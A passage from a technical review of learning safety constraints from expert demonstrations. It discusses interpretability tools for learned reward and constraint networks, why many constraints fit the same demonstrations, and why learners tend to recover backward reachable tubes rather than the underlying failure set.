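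In a second driving task, the agent changes lanes with no other vehicles nearby. The state is the distance to the target lane and the action is the sideways speed, so a two-dimensional plot again shows the whole constraint function. The learned constraint forbids moving away from the target lane when the car is far from it and allows either direction when the car is close. Gaurav and colleagues consider this satisfactory, but it reads more like a description of the task than a traffic rule. A reader can notice this only because the whole function can be plotted.

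Other published examples also use few inputs or a spatial rule. For the Ant, Gaurav and colleagues feed the constraint network a single coordinate, so the result is one curve. Anwar and colleagues retrained theirs on two position coordinates to transfer the constraint from the Ant to a simpler robot, because the other inputs were specific to the Ant's body. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues uses grid worlds to visualise recovered constraints. In the October 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, a red region marks where a simulated quadcopter must not fly, with its trajectories drawn alongside. Such a picture works for a rule about the position of obstacles, but it would work less well if the forbidden region also depended on the quadcopter's speed.

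### Features that merely accompany the rule

One benefit of leaving out inputs is that the network cannot rely on them for the wrong reasons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever a human driver brakes. An algorithm that learns from this driver may learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light is never the reason for braking.

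Something similar could happen with the Ant. It moves backwards more easily than forwards, so agents that ignore the rule tend to run backwards while the experts run forwards. Backward speed then separates the two groups about as well as position does. A network that penalised backward speed would keep the robot from running past −3, but it would also forbid a harmless step back at x = 10 and allow the robot to stand still at −5. Finding this error requires knowing which inputs the network uses, and several tools exist for this. The closest tests of these tools were done on learned rewards, which resemble constraint functions because both use a network to turn a situation into a single number.

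*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) was, as far as its authors knew, the first work to apply such tools to reward networks. It uses two kinds of saliency map, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. One measures how fast the output changes with each input, and the other measures the effect of blurring one region of an image at a time. In one experiment, an agent moved through an 11-by-11 grid towards a goal block and received a reward of 1 for covering it. The reward network was given images from before and after each move. It should have used the first image to locate the goal and the second to determine whether the agent was on it, but the saliency map showed that it relied mainly on the second.

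This suggested that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, because the agent hides the goal when it gets there. Tests on hand-made images confirmed this. The output was close to 1 when the goal was removed, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one of them. On ordinary data, the network's outputs had closely matched the true reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, another reward network responded mostly to the score display on the screen.

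The tools found these errors but could not predict how much they would matter. In a new grid with two goals, the faulty reward gave very different values from the true reward, yet agents trained on it performed almost equally well. The paper explains that saliency methods treat every change in the output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the best behaviour, but a small change that reverses the order of the two best options can change it completely. The same limitation should apply to constraints, where a change in cost matters only if it affects which behaviour fits the budget. The paper also warns that its methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to, so they may give people a false sense of security.

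### Newer tools, tested on larger networks

Since 2025, researchers have gone further by examining the internal activity of reward models for language models. These networks take a question and an answer and output a score for the answer's quality. Developers train them on pairs of answers in which one is preferred and then use the scores to train chatbots.

One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that represents the activity inside the first as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable theme. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied one to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. It had 16,384 features, too many to examine one by one, so they ranked the features by how differently each responded to preferred and rejected answers. They then had the language model GPT-4o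 rate the top ones for relevance to safety, and kept 32 features with the highest rating. The top-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

To check GPT-4o's judgement, Shi and colleagues compared its ratings with those of people on 500 random features. Over 80 per cent of the ratings were identical and none differed by more than 2 points on a 5-point scale. This shows that people and GPT-4o agree about the same excerpts of text, but not that a feature plays the part its label suggests. A second experiment provides better evidence. Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to pick out the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, and reversed the labels on a small share of those pairs. Reward models trained on the altered data became much worse at judging safety but hardly worse at judging ordinary chat. The 32 features seem to track something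 real, although they are only 0.2 per cent of all the features.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model itself. The final score is then a weighted sum of feature activities:

$$r=\sum_i z_i\,w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. One feature responds to calculations and programming and has a small positive weight. An engineer can change a single weight, and in a case study on safety features this shifted the scores in the expected direction with little effect elsewhere. Of the designs described here, this one comes closest to a readable score, but the larger model has about 65,000 features, and up to 192 can be active for one answer. Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret them all by hand, so GPT-4o writes the descriptions.

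The features of a robot's constraint function would probably be harder to label than those of a language model. GPT-4o can describe a language model's feature from the passages that activate it, but there is no equally natural way to read a list of joint angles and torques.

An exact breakdown of a score can also point to the wrong cause. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studied two open reward models with 8 billion parameters each. The last step in these models is a sum, so Nadaf could divide each score exactly among 64 components, two in each of 32 layers. Nadaf then swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured how much the score changed. For one pair of answers, a component in the last layer contributed the most to the score, 5.60 points, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points.

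Across the components, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a late component but not for an early one. The test used only three pairs of answers per model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it still shows that knowing where a high score comes from is different from knowing what would lower it. Someone inspecting a constraint needs to know what would lower the score, because the rule consists of what would have to change for an action to become permitted.

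*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that methods for understanding neural networks through their internal workings have lagged behind what the networks can do, and that it is unclear whether these methods are sufficient for the most serious failures. It lists features that differ from one training run to the next among the known problems with sparse autoencoders. It also describes applying these methods beyond transformers, the type of network behind language models, as an open problem. The constraint networks of Anwar and colleagues and of Gaurav and colleagues are not transformers, and are small and simple by comparison. Probing them takes little compute, but a tool that works on a language model may not work on them.

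### Which constraints are easier to read

Gaurav and colleagues are more optimistic. Citing a 2018 paper by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, they write that constraints can often represent behaviour more interpretably than a reward function alone. A good argument for this is that a person only has to know where the boundary lies to understand a hard constraint, but has to compare the values of many outcomes to understand a reward. A rule can also be much simpler than the behaviour it governs. For example, the Ant's rule can be written in one line, while its walk involves dozens of joint positions and forces.

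The argument is strongest when a constraint has a clear boundary and involves a few quantities that people have already named. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) gives an example at a simulated road intersection. The designers defined four indicators of undesirable events, such as driving too fast or leaving the road, and each constraint limits how often one of these events may occur. Such a limit is easy to understand, but the designers had already specified much of it by choosing the four events. The method can also include the other features, such as the car's speed and heading, but it then needs a larger and more varied dataset to learn that those features are safe.

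A neural network can learn a simple rule without being readable, because the function that approximates the rule need not be simple. Designers can require a readable form from the start, such as a decision tree or a logical formula. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can reduce performance for learned rewards, so it explains the function after training. Engineers who already know which quantities matter can also choose a few inputs by hand, as in the motorway plots. They know this least in tasks like off-road driving, where the rule was learned from experts because it was hard to write down.

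## Can different constraints explain the same demonstrations?

In the two-route example, the short route has a total reward of −4, the long one has −6, and all ten demonstrations take the long one. Suppose the short route passes through three cells, A, B and C, that the long route avoids. Forbidding any one or more of these cells closes the short route and gives the ten demonstrations a likelihood of 1, so seven different sets of forbidden cells explain the demonstrations equally well.

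Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm would score the three cells equally, because a noisy planner is equally likely to pass through each. It would pick one arbitrarily, say A, and stop, since no further prohibition could improve the fit. The resulting rule, "do not enter A", is easy to read, but the expert may have been avoiding C. More demonstrations of the long route would still show only that at least one of the three cells is forbidden, because they too would have a likelihood of 1 under all seven rules.

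The choice matters when the agent is given another task. Suppose the best route for the new task goes through B but not through A or C. An agent that has learned to avoid only A will take that route. Four of the seven combinations include B, so if all seven are equally plausible, there is a 57 per cent chance that the agent breaks the rule. Forbidding all three cells would prevent this but might also block legal routes. No cell appears in all seven combinations, so forbidding only what they share would forbid nothing, and the agent would go back to the short route, which certainly breaks the rule.

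### What else the demonstrations leave open

The size of a cost is even less certain than its location. Doubling both the cost and the budget doesn't change which behaviour is allowed. Many algorithms also train the agent to maximise $r-\lambda c$, the reward minus the cost times a weight $\lambda$, so a smaller weight can offset a larger cost. In the two-route example, an agent that always takes the best route will switch to the long one when $\lambda c$ on the short route exceeds 2. A cost of 3 with a weight of 1, a cost of 1 with a weight of 3 and a cost of 50 with a weight of 1 therefore all produce the same behaviour. If the reward were unknown too, a reward of −7 for the short route and no cost would also fit.

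Constraints can also place the cost at different points on the same path. If every trajectory that enters A continues to B, and B can be reached only through A, then a cost of 1 on A and a cost of 1 on B give every policy the same total, apart from discounting. No behaviour in that environment can distinguish the two, but they would differ if B later gained another entrance. Qadri and colleagues show that a learned constraint often marks the backward reachable tube, the states from which breaking the rule is unavoidable, instead of the place where the violation happens.

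Finally, there are some states that neither the expert nor the agent has reason to visit. Kim, Swamy and colleagues note in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) that it is unclear how to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. If the example had 20 more cells that lie on neither route, the number of perfect explanations would rise from seven to about 7.3 million, because each new cell could be forbidden or permitted without affecting the fit.

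### Why learned constraints tend to be too strict

An algorithm that only maximises likelihood ends up forbidding whatever the expert did not do, such as the legal detour in the three-route example. Kim and colleagues describe the same problem as a game. One player chooses a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint, and the other chooses a constraint that this policy violates as much as possible compared with the expert's policy. Many algorithms give the policy a bonus for randomness, so it occasionally visits every state it can reach. The second player then gains by forbidding every state that the expert did not visit. A threshold or a regulariser limits this, but someone has to choose its strength.

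A method can also learn strict constraints deliberately. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) considers soft constraints and uses the fact that any mixture of safe policies is safe, because mixing policies also mixes their average costs. If speed is the only relevant feature and two safe drivers average 30 and 50 km/h, a policy that averages 40 must also be safe. The method permits only such mixtures, so it rules out averages of both 25 and 55. The paper proves that this is the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe from the demonstrations. For any policy outside it, there are rewards and constraints under which the demonstrations are optimal and that policy is unsafe.

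Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to mixtures of past behaviour cannot meaningfully generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The other paper answers that the permitted set grows with the variety of the demonstrations, and that the lost reward eventually falls to zero if new tasks resemble the old ones. Both points seem right, but for different amounts of data. With few demonstrations, guaranteeing safety requires forbidding a lot of harmless behaviour.

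### What safe demonstrations can prove

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) counts how many possible constraints fit the demonstrations in a small example. A robot on a 5-by-5 grid takes the shortest path to its goal without entering a hidden U-shaped region. Before any demonstrations, the forbidden region could be any of $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) sets of cells. Each demonstration shows that every cell on its path is allowed and that every shorter path to the same goal contains at least one forbidden cell, or the robot would have taken it.

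| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the safe paths | Sets that also fit the shorter, unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in only two cells. No task has a shorter path through just one of these cells, so the expert may be avoiding either or both. This ambiguity remains even though the grid is tiny, the expert is perfect and the reward is known.

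Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit for hard constraints on states. To be sure that a state is unsafe, an algorithm needs a trajectory that achieves a better objective value than the demonstration and on which every other state is safe. The robot must therefore be able to step into the unsafe region and straight out again. If it moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, this is possible only within $\Delta x$ of the region's edge. For example, if the region is a round pond 10 metres across and each step covers at most half a metre, demonstrations can prove at most the outer half-metre ring unsafe, which is 19 per cent of the pond's area. In continuous time, the ring shrinks to the pond's edge.

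A robot with the same step length could not reach the middle of the pond without crossing the ring, so the lack of proof that the middle is forbidden would not matter. But it would matter for a drone that could land there. The provable part can also be much smaller than the ring. When the expert minimises path length, entering the region at a single point along a long straight edge does not shorten the path, so the algorithm cannot prove that any part of that edge is forbidden.

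A different approach is to describe all the possible answers. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover the *feasible constraint set*, which contains the constraint functions that explain the expert's policy without forbidding more than necessary. Write $V^c(s)$ for the expected total cost of following the expert from state $s$, and $Q^c(s,a)$ for the expected total cost of first taking action $a$ and then following the expert. $A^r(s,a)$ is the total reward gained by taking $a$ first instead of following the expert from the start. A function $c$ belongs to the set if it meets these conditions for every state and action:

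- If the expert sometimes takes $a$, then $Q^c(s,a)=V^c(s)$.
- If the expert never takes $a$ and $A^r(s,a)>0$, then $Q^c(s,a)>V^c(s)$.
- If the expert never takes $a$ and $A^r(s,a)\le 0$, then $Q^c(s,a)\le V^c(s)$.

The second condition says that a profitable action the expert never takes must cost more than the expert's own behaviour, but not how much more. Yue and colleagues also write the set as a formula:

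$$c=A^r\zeta+(E-\gamma P)V^c$$

In the first term, $\zeta$ scales the penalty on profitable deviations. The second term moves costs between successive states, as with cells A and B above, and is zero for hard constraints. $P$ contains the transition probabilities, and $E$ assigns each state's value to all of its actions.

The third condition is a choice to treat an action as permitted if the expert had nothing to gain from it, even though the true constraint may forbid it. In two of the four grid worlds that Yue and colleagues tested, the recovered constraint never fully matched the true one, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route. Their definition therefore tends to permit too much, while fitting the likelihood tends to forbid too much, and the demonstrations do not show which is right.

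Yue and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed to recover this set with high probability. For the simpler of their two algorithms, and leaving out logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\eta^2}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\eta$ is the tolerated error in total cost, so halving the error quadruples the bound. The factor $\sigma$ is large when the expert gives up little reward to obey the rule, and halving the smallest such loss roughly quadruples the bound. $\sigma$ also grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bound about a millionfold. The bound is a worst case, and real problems may need far fewer samples. But the proof assumes that the algorithm can observe the expert's choice in every state it visits, which is not possible with a fixed set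 of recordings.

Even with unlimited samples, an algorithm could only recover the exact feasible set, which would still contain all the alternative constraints. The bound describes how quickly an algorithm can learn which constraints are consistent with the expert's behavior, but it gives no way to identify the one the expert obeyed.

### Demonstrations from many tasks

Seeing where experts go can rule out more explanations than seeing them avoid the same place again. If an expert with a different goal walks through A, that rules out the four explanations in which A is forbidden. If another expert walks through B, the only remaining explanation is that only C is forbidden.

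Kim and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated maze with ten tasks, each with its own goal in the rightmost column. On a 10-by-10 map of the maze, 36 cells are walls. A network trained on one task marked all 36 as walls, but also marked 15 open cells, including seven of the ten goals. Training a separate network for each task and averaging their costs was no better, and marked 16 open cells as walls. Taking the highest cost across the ten networks was worse, and marked 33. A single network trained on all ten tasks matched the true map in every cell after Kim and colleagues applied a cut-off to its costs.

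This is a strong result for a maze whose paths cover most of the open space, but exact recovery requires much more in general. A soft constraint limits the average total cost, so it separates safe policies from unsafe ones by a flat boundary in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair. Kim and colleagues conclude that determining this boundary takes as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs, just as determining a line in a plane takes two points. On a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, that means 400 experts, each optimal and limited by the constraint. Even then, the cost would be known only up to scale. And no number of experts would be enough to distinguish a cost on A from a cost on B if every path through one goes through the other.

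Kim and colleagues therefore call recovery of the constraint "a red herring on realistic problems" and aim for safe behaviour instead. They prove that, given enough tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution, an agent trained on the learned constraint will on average be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks from that distribution. In one experiment with noise added to the experts' actions, the algorithm did not recover the true limits exactly, but the agent was as safe as the experts and earned more reward. That may be enough for an engineer who only needs an agent for similar tasks, but not for someone who wants to read the rule or use it on tasks unlike those in the demonstrations.

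Experts with different preferences could provide similar variety. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published in May 2026, one type of expert likes grass, another likes rocks, and neither may enter water. The method sorts their unlabelled trajectories into types and learns each type's preferences, along with a shared list of forbidden cells. To test whether the sorting matters, the paper also runs a version that assumes a single type on the same trajectories. Over 50 runs, the score for finding forbidden cells (F1, which combines missed cells and false alarms) was 0.907 with two types and 0.891 with one. The scores varied by more than 0.1 from run to run, so modelling the preferences separately did not clearly improve identification of the constraint in this test.

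Learning the preferences also brings back the trade-off between reward and cost. The method gave water a negative weight for both types of expert and also marked the water cells as forbidden. Either the dislike or the prohibition could explain much of the experts' avoidance of water.

### Inferring violations from safe data

The method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 tries to get more out of each demonstration. It relies partly on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at the best point of a constrained problem. Leaving out the terms for the robot's motion, they are

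$$\nabla r=\lambda\nabla c,\qquad \lambda c=0,\qquad c\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

If a small change to the expert's action would increase the reward, then $\nabla r$ is not zero, so $\lambda$ is not zero and the constraint must be at its limit there. The conditions also give the direction of the forbidden region. But they apply only where the expert went, and they don't determine the scale of $c$, since doubling $\lambda$ and halving $c$ leaves them unchanged.

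To learn about other places, Zhang and colleagues randomly change 24 steps of the expert's actions at a time and use their learned motion model to find alternatives with higher reward. They prove that with a perfect expert and perfect predictions, each of these alternatives must break the rule at some step, but they can't tell which one, the same problem as with cells A, B and C. Training then raises the average cost over all 24 steps, so some of the increase falls on harmless steps. On a simulated running robot that must not go back past a certain point, none of the selected alternatives broke the rule at the first step, but 83 per cent did at the last. Across five robot tasks, between 75 and 100 per cent of the states in the selected alternatives were actual violations.

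Zhang and colleagues also trained the constraint with each source of evidence alone. They then measured what share of the steps in a set of imperfect runs each version would permit:

| Task | True constraint | Alternatives only | Optimality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Blocked Ant | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Blocked Hopper | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Half Cheetah | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
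| Walker | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With the alternatives alone, the learned constraint forbade everything. With the optimality conditions alone, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks. Combining the two came closer on average but was too strict on every task, and on Blocked Hopper it permitted only about half of what the true constraint allows. Even matching the true constraint's percentage of permitted steps would not prove the learned constraint correct, since it could permit different steps.

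In four two-dimensional mazes, the learned forbidden regions had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also had access to unsafe runs. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues classed the highest-scoring 15 per cent of each map as unsafe. The test therefore shows that the method finds roughly where the forbidden regions are, but not that it can determine their size.

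Knowing the form of the rule removes most of the alternatives, but the learned rule can still be wrong. In a separate test on the Blocked Ant, the only unknown was how far back the robot may go, and the true limit was −3. Zhang and colleagues' method for rules of known form returned −2.05, which is too strict, and the earlier method returned −3.99, which is too lax. Zhang and colleagues link their own error to slightly suboptimal demonstrations. Both answers are easy to read, but nobody could tell which was closer without knowing the true limit.

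### Does the constraint need to be separate from the reward?

An agent trained on $r-\lambda c$ responds only to the difference, so researchers have asked whether to learn a separate constraint at all. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could instead find a correction to the known reward, without solving a constrained problem in every round of training.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that, for a single task, a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with a suitable penalty in the reward. This holds if some policy can satisfy the constraint and the objective includes a term, such as a bonus for randomness, that makes the best policy unique.

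A small example shows why that term matters. An agent can go fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or slowly, for no reward and no cost. If its average cost must not exceed 0.5, the best policy is to toss a fair coin to choose between them. Without a bonus for randomness, no penalty on cost makes this the only optimal policy. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always goes fast and breaks the limit, and if it is above 10, the agent always goes slowly. At exactly 10, every policy is equally good, including always going fast. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves more generally that, in some constrained problems, any reward inferred from the expert also has unsafe optimal policies. In this example, adding a bonus for randomness to a penalty of 10 makes the coin toss the only optimal policy.

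As in the survey's example of two routes, a penalty fitted to one set of rewards can fail under another. If going fast earns 20 in a second task, tossing a coin is still the best policy within the budget, but the penalty would now have to be 20. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* also proves that sometimes no single penalty suits both tasks. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by sharing the cost function between tasks but giving each task its own weight $\lambda$. A constrained learner sets this weight automatically by adjusting it until the agent is within budget.

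In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that correcting the reward takes fewer samples than learning a constraint, but that the corrected reward may fail to keep an agent safe in a new environment. Transferring a constraint reduces this problem, so learning one is worth the extra samples if the agent will be used outside the environment of the demonstrations.

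In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) split the expert's overall reward into a task reward, which they do not need to know in advance, and a remainder that serves as a soft constraint on other tasks. But a total of −7 for some route could be −4 for the task and −3 for the constraint, or −5 and −2, so choosing a split requires assumptions beyond the demonstrations.

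A separate constraint also carries its mistakes into new environments, so it matters how exact a learned function must be to work in them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward is not. They show that a learned reward is guaranteed to work under new dynamics and new constraints only if it is correct up to an added constant, and the expert's behaviour generally does not determine the reward that precisely. Their theorem does not cover unknown costs, but the seven explanations of the short route show that behaviour can leave a constraint just as uncertain.

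## Does the method recover the rule, or the states from which breaking it is unavoidable?

A driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree also has to avoid any state in which hitting it has become unavoidable. Suppose a car is heading straight for a tree on a track too narrow for steering, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop. If it is only 15 metres away at that speed, it hasn't crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent it. Good drivers never get into this state, so an algorithm that learns from recordings of their driving cannot tell whether the rule forbids the state itself or only the crash that follows.

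Control engineers have names for the two sets of states involved. The *failure set* contains the states in which the violation has already happened, which here means the car touching the tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set and every state from which the violation is no longer avoidable. For a car at distance $d$ with speed $v$ and braking power $b$, the tube is

$$d\le \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

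The failure set depends only on where the tree is, while the tube also depends on the car's brakes and on possible disturbances. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the tube as the states from which a system will enter the failure set within a given time under the worst possible disturbance, whatever the controls do. A car 30 metres from the tree and travelling at 20 metres per second can stop in time on a dry track. If a wet patch might cut its deceleration to 6 metres per second squared, it could need 33 metres to stop, so the same state belongs to the tube.

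Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal learner recovers the whole tube, and their experiment suggests that a real one comes close.

### Why an ideal learner marks the whole tube

The proof starts with a lemma that an agent told to avoid the failure set and an agent told to avoid the tube have the same optimal policies. A policy that never enters the tube never enters the failure set, because the tube contains it. A policy that enters the tube eventually enters the failure set. The two rules therefore allow the same policies, so the optimal ones are also the same. The lemma assumes that each run lasts long enough for the failure to happen. If every run ended at a finish line 10 metres before the tree, a driver could cross it at full speed, inside the tube, without crashing.

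The same argument works for any set between the two. "Do not hit the tree", "always keep your stopping distance" and "always keep half your stopping distance" all produce the same best driving.

The theorem identifies which of these sets the algorithm returns. It concerns a learner whose policies get a bonus for randomness, and the argument has three steps:

1. An agent that has not yet learned any constraint sometimes visits every state it can reach, including the tree and the states just before the crash, because the bonus gives every action some probability.
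2. The expert never enters the failure set, so by the lemma it never enters the tube. The bonus makes it visit every state outside the tube with some probability.
3. The algorithm picks the cost function that best separates the agent from the expert. This cost is infinite in the states that the expert never visits and finite in all the others.

The states with infinite cost are exactly the tube, and the learner finds them in its first round. To see why the third step separates them so sharply from other states, suppose the cost is the ratio of the time the agent spends in a state to the time the expert spends there. If the agent spends 1 per cent of its time in a state and the expert spends 0.1 per cent, the cost is 10. If the expert never visits the state, the cost is infinite, however rarely the agent visits it.

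Hardly any real expert visits every safe state. A driver with one destination may always pass the tree on the left, and the learner would then forbid the right-hand side as well. Using many tasks relaxes this assumption, because each expert can head for its own goal as long as the tasks together cover the safe states. The theorem also assumes a learner that solves every step exactly and can assign an infinite cost. Real networks have bounded outputs, and some implementations, like that of Anwar and colleagues, leave out the bonus for randomness.

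### Two cars and one obstacle

To test how much of this holds in practice, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that has to reach a goal without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state is its position and heading. It moves forwards at 0.6 unless the controls change its speed, and a disturbance can push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. In the agile version, the controls can change the forward speed by up to 1.5 and turn the car at a rate of up to 1.5. In the less agile version, both limits are 0.7.

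Suppose a car faces the obstacle along one axis and the disturbance pushes it from behind at 0.6. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, so it backs away at 0.3. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance carries it towards the obstacle at 0.5. Unless it has enough room to turn away, it is already in the tube.

For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained an expert that knew where the obstacle was and recorded well over a hundred demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then gave each car's demonstrations to the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues, which had no information about the obstacle. For comparison, they computed each car's true tube numerically on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid of states.

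In both cases the learned region looked like that car's own tube. The less agile car's region was larger, although the obstacle was the same. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to states that the experts rarely visited.

They counted a state as forbidden if its cost was above 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. A different cut-off would have made both regions larger or smaller, so a good match in size is weak evidence by itself. But they used the same cut-off for both cars, so the cut-off does not explain why one region was larger than the other. The main limitation is that they tested only one type of vehicle, with one obstacle and three state variables, few enough to compute the true tube.

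Yang and Sibai, who build on the theorem, provide some evidence from other systems. One is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep close to upright. Judging by eye, they found that the learned constraint marked most of the failure states and also the states that lead to failure. They then used learned constraints to label training data for safety filters, which correct a controller's actions when these would lead to an unsafe state, and compared the results with filters trained on true labels:

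| System | State variables | Collisions with learned labels | Collisions with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Simple car | 3 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The learned labels seem to be about as good as the true ones for the pendulum, slightly worse for the car and much worse for the quadrotor. Some of the quadrotor's collisions came from a shortcut in training, since the full procedure reduced the collision rate to 9.3 per cent. The remaining collisions suggest that learners recover the tube less accurately when there are more state variables, though three systems are too few to be sure.

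### What a reviewer would see

Suppose a learned constraint forbids a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second from being within 50 metres of a tree. If the recordings came from a truck with a braking power of 4, that region is exactly the tube. If they came from the car with a braking power of 8, the region is twice as long as it should be. The plot is the same either way, so an engineer has to know the vehicle's dynamics to tell a correct constraint from an over-strict one.

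The tube can also be harder to read than the rule behind it. The obstacle in the experiment is the same circle whichever way the car is facing, but the tube's outline changes with the car's heading. For a vehicle that gains and loses speed gradually, the outline would also change with speed. In the Ant environment, the planted rule is that x must not fall below −3. A network that also forbids x = −2.9 when the robot is running backwards at full speed has not learned that rule, but it may have correctly learned the rule's tube if the robot cannot stop in time.

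A region larger than the obstacle can have other causes. One of Yang and Sibai's robots can stop instantly, so its tube is no larger than its obstacle. The learned constraint marked the obstacle correctly but also the outlying parts of the map, because the experts had stayed near the middle. Yang and Sibai also point out that if an expert makes detours that safety doesn't require, the learner will treat the states the expert avoided as forbidden. An engineer who finds an unexpectedly large region therefore has to decide whether it comes from the vehicle's limits, gaps in the recordings or an expert's caution.

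The shape of the learned region can help show whether it is a tube. Halving the speed of the car in the first example shortens its tube from 25 metres to about 6, whereas a habit of keeping 25 metres away would produce the same region at every speed. An engineer could also compute the tube and compare it with the learned region, as Qadri and colleagues did. But for the quadrotor, a grid as fine as theirs would have $6.4\times10^{13}$ points, and the computation requires the failure set, which is usually unknown.

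According to Qadri and colleagues, researchers often test on agile systems, which gives the impression that the learned set always equals the failure set. In a grid world where the agent can stop or turn in any cell, the two sets are identical. In Kim and colleagues' maze, the learned walls match the true walls exactly. This is also compatible with the theorem, because a tube that extends only slightly beyond the walls would not show up on a 10-by-10 map. Good results on such systems are therefore weak evidence of what a learner will recover from demonstrations by a heavy vehicle.

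### Using the constraint on another vehicle

The tube depends on the vehicle's dynamics, so a constraint learned from one vehicle may not suit another. At 20 metres per second, for example, the truck needs 50 metres to stop and the car needs 25.

If the car uses the truck's constraint, it has to brake at 50 metres when 25 would be enough. It never hits the tree, but it loses time. In the setting of Qadri and colleagues, the agile car would take longer paths than necessary.

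In the opposite transfer, a truck agent trained to stay out of the car's forbidden region for a whole run ends up with the same policy as an agent told only to avoid the tree. This transfer looks more dangerous because the car's constraint allows the truck to be 40 metres from the tree at 20 metres per second. Even if the truck then brakes as hard as it can, it enters the forbidden region 10 metres from the tree, still moving at about 13 metres per second. But the agent learns during training that 40 metres is too late, and starts braking at 50.

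Every vehicle's tube contains the failure set, so an agent that stays out of any one of these tubes never breaks the rule. In the idealised case, the only lasting error is therefore excess caution. Yue and colleagues found that constraints transfer more safely than reward corrections, and they look for conditions under which a transferred constraint leads to nearly optimal behaviour.

A practical problem remains even if the learned tube is perfect. Qadri and colleagues warn that the less agile vehicle will probably enter unsafe states while it is still learning, because the constraint doesn't mark them early enough. In a simulator this only slows training, but a real truck could crash.

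The other problem is that some controllers do not plan ahead. During training, Yang and Sibai use a simple filter that simulates each possible control for a fraction of a second and rejects those that end in a forbidden state. A truck using such a filter with the car's constraint could keep driving at full speed when it was 40 metres from the tree, because a tenth of a second later it would still be 38 metres away. By the time the filter rejected any control, the truck could no longer stop in time. Such a filter needs the tube of the vehicle it controls, so a learned tube is more useful here than the failure set. Qadri and colleagues count this as a benefit of their result, because engineers normally need to know the failure set before they can compute a tube.

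### Getting from the tube back to the rule

To get a rule that people can read or use on many vehicles, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and giving every state the lowest of its learned costs. A state is then forbidden only if all the constraints forbid it, so the result is the intersection of the tubes, which they expect to approximate the failure set.

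How close the intersection gets to the failure set depends on the vehicles. The car's tube lies inside the truck's, so adding the truck doesn't shrink the intersection. Vehicles with different strengths are more useful. If one brakes well and another steers well, only the states that neither can escape stay forbidden. The intersection shrinks to the tree itself only if, for every state outside the failure set, at least one vehicle could still escape.

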